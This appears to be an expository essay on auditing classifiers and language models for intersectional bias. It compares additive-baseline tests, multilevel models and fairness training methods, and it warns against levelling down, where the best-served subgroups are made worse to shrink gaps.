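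To estimate how large the distance can be by chance, they keep each person's predicted result, randomly flip the sign of the remaining error, and add the two together. This preserves the separate effects of the attributes but cancels any interaction. They create 2,000 such datasets, refit the regression to each, and convert every subgroup's distance to a standard score so that large and small subgroups are comparable. A subgroup counts as significant only if its score is higher than the largest score in 95% of the artificial datasets. This aims to keep the chance of any false alarm across the search at 5%.

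They applied the method to 10,000 invented Indian people described by gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Thirteen open language models, plus one from DeepSeek, answered 82 questionnaire items about each person's likely personality and mood. The search covered 738 pairs of identities that at least 50 people shared.

| Average per open model | Worse than each identity alone | Additive residual distance |
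|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged | 52 (7.1%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists, so the common test also misses interactions. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the most flags in every model. The models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The effect on anxiety was small, typically 0.28 points on a 21-point scale, and it weakened or disappeared in most models after Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompts.

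Tests on artificial data support the method's main advantage. In datasets built without interactions, the common test flagged an average of 66.1 pairs, while the new one flagged 0.09. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions and tested both measures against the same improved null hypothesis, the additive distance found 84% of them and the older measure found 32%. However, they copied the planted pattern from interactions that their own method had found in real answers, which favors that method. When they rounded the artificial answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire, the method raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, or 40% by the stricter scoring they had planned in advance.

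The stricter baseline casts doubt on some earlier findings. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that biases in language models' explanations for students compound beyond what each attribute predicts, but Rahul and colleagues list it among the audits whose test can be met by disadvantages that only add up. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, tested directly for race-gender interactions and found them in several models, including two versions of Gemini with p-values of 0.023 and 0.029. It presents these tests as exploratory. Even if none of 13 chatbot versions had an interaction, 13 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about half the time.

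### Applying the method to classifier error rates

The additive baseline and the correction for many tests also work for TPRs. An auditor would fit the regression to people whose true label is positive, with approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0. Including every attribute matters more here than it did for the invented people, whose attributes were nearly independent. If Black women in the lender's data were younger than other applicants and the classifier penalized younger applicants, the age penalty could look like an interaction in a regression that left out age.

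The sign-flipping step needs checking first because it assumes that each person's error is as likely to be positive as negative. But with a TPR of 0.90, nine people in ten have an error of +0.10 and the tenth has an error of −0.90. The method held up on some artificial data that broke this assumption, but Rahul and colleagues did not test it on approvals and refusals. An auditor could avoid the issue by simulating approvals at the rates the additive regression predicts, provided those rates are all between 0 and 1.

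In a two-by-two table, the distance from the additive prediction can't show which subgroup differs from the others. The additive prediction for Grid B is 0.975 for white men, 0.825 for white women and Black men, and 0.675 for Black women. All four subgroups are 0.075 from their predictions, a quarter of the interaction. Only the table of rates shows that Black women are the ones losing loans.

Rounding is an even larger concern for classifiers. Suppose a lender's model lowers scores by 0.05 for women and by 0.05 for Black applicants, with no interaction, and approves everyone who scores at least 0.50. An applicant who would score 0.58 as a white man scores 0.53 as a white woman or a Black man and 0.48 as a Black woman, and is refused only in the last case. If many applicants are near that score, the approval rates will resemble Grid B even though the penalties in the scores are additive.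 The interaction in the decisions and the harm are real, but the remedy is to remove the two separate penalties. An auditor with access to the scores should therefore test both the scores and the decisions.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tested directly for interaction in the error rates of speech recognition systems sold by Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Herlihy and colleagues compared a regression containing only race and gender with one that also contained their interaction. The data had 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, they found an interaction with p-values below 0.001. After averaging each speaker's clips, they found clear effects of race and gender but no significant interaction.

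The speaker-level result is more trustworthy, because clips of one person's voice are not independent evidence about a group. Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the harms were at least additive, and that the data couldn't settle whether there was also an interaction. In one of four simulated datasets, their test wrongly detected an interaction between age and race when the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses a patient had.

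Most searches for unfair subgroups in classifiers don't separate added disadvantages from interaction. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer et al., 2026) compares a subgroup of a protected class with the equivalent subgroup outside it, such as Black women with white women. This comparison can find a large disparity, but it uses no additive prediction, so the disparity may come from race alone.

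### Multilevel models

Researchers in public health have a more established way to separate addition from interaction, called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, write the model as

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + u + e

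where y is a person's outcome, the x terms mark the person's sex, race and other attributes, u is the subgroup's departure from the additive prediction, and e is the person's departure from the subgroup's average. The researcher fits the model once without the x terms and once with them. The variance of u in the full model, divided by its variance in the simpler one, is the share of the differences between subgroups that comes from interaction.

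Evans and colleagues illustrate this with simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 subgroups. The variance of u fell from 9.33 to 0.80 when they added the attributes to the model, so interactions accounted for 8.6% of the original variance. Unlike the simple variance split, the model estimates individual variation separately, so it doesn't count sampling noise as interaction.

A low share can still hide a serious problem. If 383 subgroups followed the additive pattern and one did not, the share would be close to zero, so Evans and colleagues advise researchers to inspect each subgroup's u as well. But the model shrinks u more when a subgroup is smaller. With the variances in their example, a subgroup of 100 people keeps 47% of its measured departure and a subgroup of 10 keeps 8%. The Bayesian model that Foulds and colleagues proposed for small subgroups has much the same structure,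 and the same weakness when the only badly served subgroup is small.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the model usually adds effects in log-odds. Evans and colleagues recommend converting the results to probabilities, which makes them easier to read but keeps the log-odds baseline. In Grid A, a prediction built this way from the other three subgroups would give Black women an interaction of 0.10 in their favor, the difference between 0.60 and 0.50. An auditor who wants to know whether losses add up in probabilities has to fit the model on the probability scale from the start.

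Few people seem to have used MAIHDA to audit AI models. Rahul and colleagues compared it with their own method, and the two agreed on the strongest interactions in at least 12 of the 13 open models. But MAIHDA raised false alarms on 29 of 30 artificial datasets with rounded answers and no planted interactions. That is a poor record for a screening test, though rounded data were the hardest case for every method they tried, and MAIHDA is usually used to describe inequalities across many subgroups, not to guarantee that a search produces no false alarms.

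### Whether intersectionality requires interaction

Kanubala and Valera think a metric should be called "intersectional" only if it can isolate non-additive harm. They cite Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, which defines intersectional discrimination as an interaction of inseparable characteristics. Rahul and colleagues quote Crenshaw's statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". The distinction also matters in law. Someone who suffers separate race and sex discrimination can, at least in principle, complain about each. In a pattern like Grid C, white women and Black men are badly treated, but a court that looked at race and sex separately would find no gap for either.

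*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) similarly contrasts an additive model of oppression with an interactive one, and places most work on AI closer to the additive model because that work measures disparities between subgroups. This is slightly too harsh, since a table of subgroup rates assumes neither model and can be used to test for interaction.

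Evans and colleagues argue that an interaction term can't test intersectionality. In their view, intersectionality is a framework for studying how systems such as racism and sexism jointly shape people's lives, while a regression measures how those experiences affect one outcome, in one sample, at one time. A zero interaction therefore doesn't disprove the theory. They warn that research can reduce a rich theory to "merely" estimating interaction effects, and they consider the total inequality between subgroups the main point of the analysis.

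Evans and colleagues have the stronger case about harm. Grid A has no interaction, but the classifier wrongly refuses 40 of every 100 creditworthy Black women and 10 of every 100 creditworthy white men. Grid C has the largest interaction of the four grids, yet Black women are among its best-served applicants. The size of an interaction also depends on whether the auditor uses a logarithmic scale, which should not affect a refused applicant's grievance. Crenshaw's 1989 article described both kinds of harm, saying that Black women sometimes suffer the combined effects of race and sex discrimination and sometimes suffer discrimination specifically as Black women.

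The interaction is more useful for choosing a remedy because it shows whether fixing the race gap and the sex gap separately would be enough. Separate legal claims can still understate additive harm. A Black woman in Grid A who compared herself only with white women, or only with Black men, could show a loss of 0.15, although she is 0.30 behind white men.

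## What happens when a model is trained to shrink the maximum gap

A lender that finds a large gap will probably want a classifier with a smaller one. The direct way to get it is to add the gap to the quantity that training minimizes:

training loss = prediction error + λ × (highest subgroup TPR − lowest subgroup TPR)

λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Raising the lowest TPR by one point reduces the penalty by the same amount as lowering the highest by one point. Changing any other subgroup's TPR doesn't affect the penalty unless that subgroup becomes the new highest or lowest.

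In the earlier example with TPRs of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the middle TPR can therefore fall to 0.2 without changing the penalty. The error term still counts the extra refusals, but only like any other mistakes. If the middle subgroup makes up 5% of creditworthy applicants, this drop lowers overall TPR by 2 points, and training will still produce it if the change reduces errors slightly more elsewhere.

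This freedom shrinks along with the gap, since no subgroup can trail the best one by more than the maximum gap. But the gap may have shrunk because the model now does worse on the best subgroup.

### Closing the gap from above

In Grid B, lowering the other three subgroups' TPRs from 0.90 to Black women's 0.60 brings the maximum gap to zero. It also raises the number of creditworthy people refused loans from 70 to 160, without giving loans to any more Black women. Philosophers call this levelling down, and have long used such cases to object to valuing equality for its own sake.

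Training can drift this way because a classifier can always refuse more white men, but it needs better information about Black women applicants to approve more who are creditworthy without also approving more who will default. With many subgroups, the damage is also hard to see in the overall figures. If one of 48 equal subgroups is ahead and its TPR falls by 30 percentage points, the overall TPR falls by only about 0.6 points.

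### *Fair Without Leveling Down*

In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this effect in crossed groups. In their comparison of two models, the lowest and highest true positive rates are 0.50 and 0.60 for the first and 0.65 and 0.95 for the second. Differential fairness, the log-ratio measure, is 0.18 for the first model and 0.38 for the second, so the first counts as fairer even though its lowest and highest rates are both below the second's.

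Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, mixes an absolute part with a relative part:

score = α × (1 − lowest) + (1 − α) × (1 − highest) / (1 − lowest)

A lower score is supposed to mean a fairer model. The score depends only on the worst-off subgroup's rate when α = 1, and only on the comparison between subgroups when α = 0. The suggested α is 0.75 where errors harm some groups more than others, and 0.5 by default.

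The relative part of the formula looks like a mistake, because it equals 1, its worst possible value, when all subgroups have the same rate. The paper also says that the ranking of the two example models reverses at α = 0.81, which is true only if the ratio is subtracted from 1. With that correction, the first model scores 0.50α + 0.20(1 − α) and the second 0.35α + 0.86(1 − α), which are equal at α = 0.81. But the published results fit the uncorrected formula. For one ordinary model with TPRs from 0.45 to 0.84, the paper reports 0.43, while the printed formula gives 0.42 and the corrected one gives 0.63.

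Neither version handles Grid B well. The table uses α = 0.5 and the highest and lowest rates.

| | Grid B | Everyone at 0.60 | Everyone at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Corrected formula | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The printed formula penalizes levelling down, but it also scores Grid B as fairer than a classifier that serves everyone as well as it serves white men. Under the corrected formula, levelling down scores better than leaving Grid B unchanged. Both formulas depend only on the highest and lowest rates, so neither score would change if a middle subgroup's rate fell from 0.6 to 0.2.

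The experiments are more useful than the score, because Maheshwari and colleagues report the best-off and worst-off subgroups' rates alongside it. They used four datasets, each with four demographic attributes: CelebA (202,599 photographs of faces that the model labels as smiling or not), a collection of tweets labeled for hate speech, and two sets of written answers, one labeled for numeracy and the other for anxiety. They compared an ordinary model with four fairness methods. Adversarial training discourages the model from encoding people's attributes, and INLP removes the parts of its internal representation that predict them. FairGrad changes the weight of each group during training, and Fair MixUp trains on blends of examples from different groups.

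On CelebA, FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% in the best-off subgroup and from 36% to 39% in the worst-off. Differential fairness still improved, falling from 0.36 to 0.34. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that gains under earlier measures hid losses like these, and that the fairness methods did not consistently beat the ordinary model.

The paper's tables support the warning but show few cases as clear as that one. They contain 32 comparisons with the ordinary model, covering four methods, four datasets, and both true and false positive rates. Differential fairness improved in 20 of them. Among those 20, the best-off subgroup did worse in seven and the worst-off subgroup did better in 17. The paper counts a method as levelling down if either subgroup does worse. This includes cases like INLP on the numeracy data, where the highest TPR fell from 0.87 to 0.84 but the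 lowest rose from 0.61 to 0.66. Many of the changes are also smaller than the variation between the five runs.

A separate experiment suggests that crossing more attributes makes the worst-off subgroup harder to help. With one attribute on CelebA, the best fairness method improved the worst-off group's rate by 0.26 over the ordinary model. With four attributes, only adversarial training improved it, by 0.03. Maheshwari and colleagues explain the decline by the smaller number of training examples in each subgroup.

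### More recent evidence

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down across subgroups defined by race and sex in US census data. It resulted from a method that sets a separate approval threshold for each group so that both true and false positive rates match across groups. The method cut the larger of the two maximum gaps by 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-off subgroup.

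Part of that loss arises because the method is designed to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy fell 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-off subgroup. These figures don't show whether creditworthy people lost approvals or other people gained them.

Suppose that at a false positive rate of 10%, a lender's scores can reach a true positive rate of 90% for white men but only 60% for Black women. No threshold for Black women gives both a 10% false positive rate and a 90% true positive rate, so the lender can equalize both rates only by moving white men to a worse combination.

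Tomar also found that few auditors would accept the result, because only 1.7% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap kept accuracy within a point of the ordinary model's. The other methods, which changed the training data or its weights, harmed crossed subgroups no more often than rerunning the ordinary model did. This is evidence against one widely used technique, not against fairness training in general.

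In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. The eight methods they tested on 44 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as census and credit records, mostly moved benefits from one group to another. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's TPR rose by a large amount in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, and the advantaged group's TPR fell by a large amount in 25.0% to 62.5%. These percentages appear to come from the 32 tasks with a single attribute, so they are weaker evidence about crossed groups.

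A transfer like this is easier to defend than levelling down, because somebody gains. It may also be avoidable. When Chen and colleagues applied the best method only to disadvantaged groups, those groups gained and the others kept their benefits. The overall selection rate averaged only 0.01 higher than when they applied it to everyone. With crossed attributes, though, the developer first has to decide who counts as disadvantaged. In Grid C that would be white women and Black men, but not Black women.

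### Other training targets

The table shows how four measures respond to the fall of a middle subgroup between 0.1 and 0.8 and to the levelling down of Grid B.

| | Middle TPR falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | Three TPRs fall from 0.90 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap | stays at 0.70 | improves from 0.30 to 0 |
| Average pairwise gap | stays at 0.47 | improves from 0.15 to 0 |
| Variance | worsens from 0.087 to 0.096 | improves from 0.017 to 0 |
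| Lowest TPR | stays at 0.10 | stays at 0.60 |

Using every subgroup's rate doesn't prevent levelling down, since any measure of inequality is at its minimum when all subgroups do equally badly. Maximizing the lowest rate removes the incentive to level down but doesn't forbid it, and it ignores the middle subgroups just as the maximum gap does. A developer could account for the middle subgroups by raising the lowest rate as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

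The lowest TPR is a poor target by itself, because approving everybody raises every TPR to 1. Worst-group training therefore usually minimizes the highest error or loss in any group. According to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), this does not guarantee smaller gaps, although it did reduce them in some studies. Raising the lowest TPR can conflict with shrinking the gap. Of the two models from *Fair Without Leveling Down*, the one whose lowest TPR is higher has three times the gap. Blind Pareto Fairness, a method in the survey, adds a condition that rules out any model if an alternative has lower risk for every group.

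### APFEx and the average gap

APFEx, the training method of Mondal and colleagues, penalizes all the pairwise gaps:

training loss = λ × prediction loss + average of |r_g − r_h| over all pairs

With λ set to 0.1, the algorithm searches for adjustments that improve accuracy and fairness together, shifts weight to whichever is lagging, and tries random combinations when progress stalls.

With three subgroups, the average gap is always two-thirds of the maximum gap, so the middle subgroup again has no effect. With four subgroups, the penalty falls if either of the two lower TPRs rises or either of the two higher ones falls. An improvement for the second-best subgroup therefore counts as an increase in unfairness.

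Mondal and colleagues tested the crossed-group version on five datasets, with ten runs each. On four of them, the maximum gaps in TPR and selection rate were 0.0000 in every run. They call this "complete bias elimination", but the accuracies suggest a less favorable explanation.

| | Ordinary model | APFEx, one fairness penalty | APFEx, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
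| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.651 | 0.458 | 0.542 |
| German Credit | 0.772 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Heart disease | 0.822 | 0.424 | 0.576 |

On both COMPAS and heart disease, the two APFEx accuracies add up to 1, as they would if one version gave everyone a positive label and the other gave everyone a negative one. The Adult accuracy is about what a program would score by labeling everybody a low earner. A classifier that gives everyone the same label has no gaps, as *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) points out for demographic parity, but it ignores all the information about them. The results don't include subgroup rates, which would show whether this happened. Still, gaps of exactly zero in ten runs are very hard to explain otherwise, especially on the heart data, where each test set had about 45 people.

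CelebA is the exception, because the classifier clearly did not collapse there. Accuracy fell only from 0.859 to 0.849, and the reported TPR gap fell from about 0.20 to 0.006. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the 0.20 for the ordinary model also appears in the paper's comparison of single attributes and may not describe crossed subgroups.

### Exact constraints

A developer can also set a limit and look for the most accurate model that respects it. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* does this with a solver for problems that contain yes-or-no variables. It minimizes balanced error, which averages the error rates for people with positive and negative labels, subject to a condition on every subgroup g:

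(share of all people who are in g and have a negative label) × |overall false positive rate − g's false positive rate| ≤ γ

The experiments used five sets of 2018 census data from California, one of which had 56 million possible subgroups. Writing out a condition for each would be impractical, so the program finds a good classifier, then searches for the subgroup that classifier treats worst. If the classifier breaks the limit for that subgroup, the program adds a condition for it and solves the problem again. The program never needed more than 47 conditions.

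With the limit γ set to 0.01 for four datasets and 0.005 for the fifth, the classifiers met it almost exactly on the training data. On new data they sometimes exceeded it, mostly by less than half its value. The loss of accuracy was modest and in some cases negligible. A classifier that gives everyone the same label would also meet the limit, but its balanced error would be 50%, so the solver should choose one with lower error whenever it can.

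One drawback is that the method is hard to scale. The main experiments trained simple linear classifiers on data from 10,000 people with a four-hour time limit, and the solver did poorly with more complicated rules. Another drawback is that the condition weights each deviation by subgroup size, so, like the measure of Kearns and colleagues, it leaves the smallest subgroups unprotected.

The same approach could rule out levelling down directly. A developer could add a floor for each subgroup:

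TPR after training ≥ TPR of the ordinary model

This floor protects the middle subgroups as well as the best-off. There may be no classifier that meets both the floor and the limit on gaps, in which case the developer learns that equality would make some subgroup worse off. The floor is only as good as the ordinary model used to set it, so a developer shouldn't be free to choose a weak one.

### When a lower rate for the best-off is defensible

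Levelling down is easiest to defend when people compete for the same thing. Suppose an employer uses Grid B's classifier to shortlist 100 qualified candidates from each subgroup, then fills its posts at random from the 330 it approves. Black women have 60 of those approvals, so they can expect 18% of the posts. If the other three TPRs fell to 0.60, Black women would have 60 of 240 approvals and could expect 25%, although their TPR had not changed. The argument doesn't carry over to medical screening, where missing one patient's cancer doesn't help another patient.

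Shrinking the gap between groups may help nobody if the total being shared out can fall. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that must show important ads, such as job ads, equally often to two groups. When other advertisers competed strongly for users' attention, the platform's most profitable way to comply was to show fewer job ads to the better-served group, and nobody benefited. Requiring the platform to show as many job ads in total as before prevented this and made the platform bear the cost.

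*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar problem in practice. A system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement reduced the differences measured under the settlement. But it also made the ads more expensive for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities, and the settlement had no rule against this kind of levelling down.

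A maximum gap is, however, easy to write into such a settlement. A regulator can require that no two subgroups' TPRs differ by more than 0.05 and check this from the classifier's decisions and the true labels, without knowing how the developer trained it. The regulator can add a floor for each subgroup or a fixed total in one more sentence.

### Comparing rates before and after training

The most useful check is to list every subgroup's rate for the ordinary model and the one with the fairness penalty, using the same test data. The table starts from Grid B and shows three ways to reach a maximum gap of 0.05.

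| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Creditworthy people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 70 |
| Levelling down | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 145 |
| Transfer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 85 |
| Levelling up | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 45 |

The developer should also report false positive rates, since a lender can raise every group's true positive rate by approving people who will default. Comparing the model's accuracy with the accuracy of giving everyone the most common label would show whether the model has collapsed, as APFEx appears to have done.

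Reporting only the lowest rate before and after is not enough, because the two rates may belong to different subgroups. In Tomar's experiments, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy changed in 73% of the cases where threshold-setting harmed crossed groups. It also changed in 58% of comparisons between two runs of the ordinary model, so Tomar recommends reporting which subgroup is worst off and how often that changes on a rerun.

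Testing both models on the same people also lets the auditor count the people whose decisions changed. Suppose the TPR for 50 creditworthy Black women rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because seven of them gain approval and two lose it. If the new model were no better for creditworthy Black women in general, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the lender would need to test more of them before claiming that training had helped.
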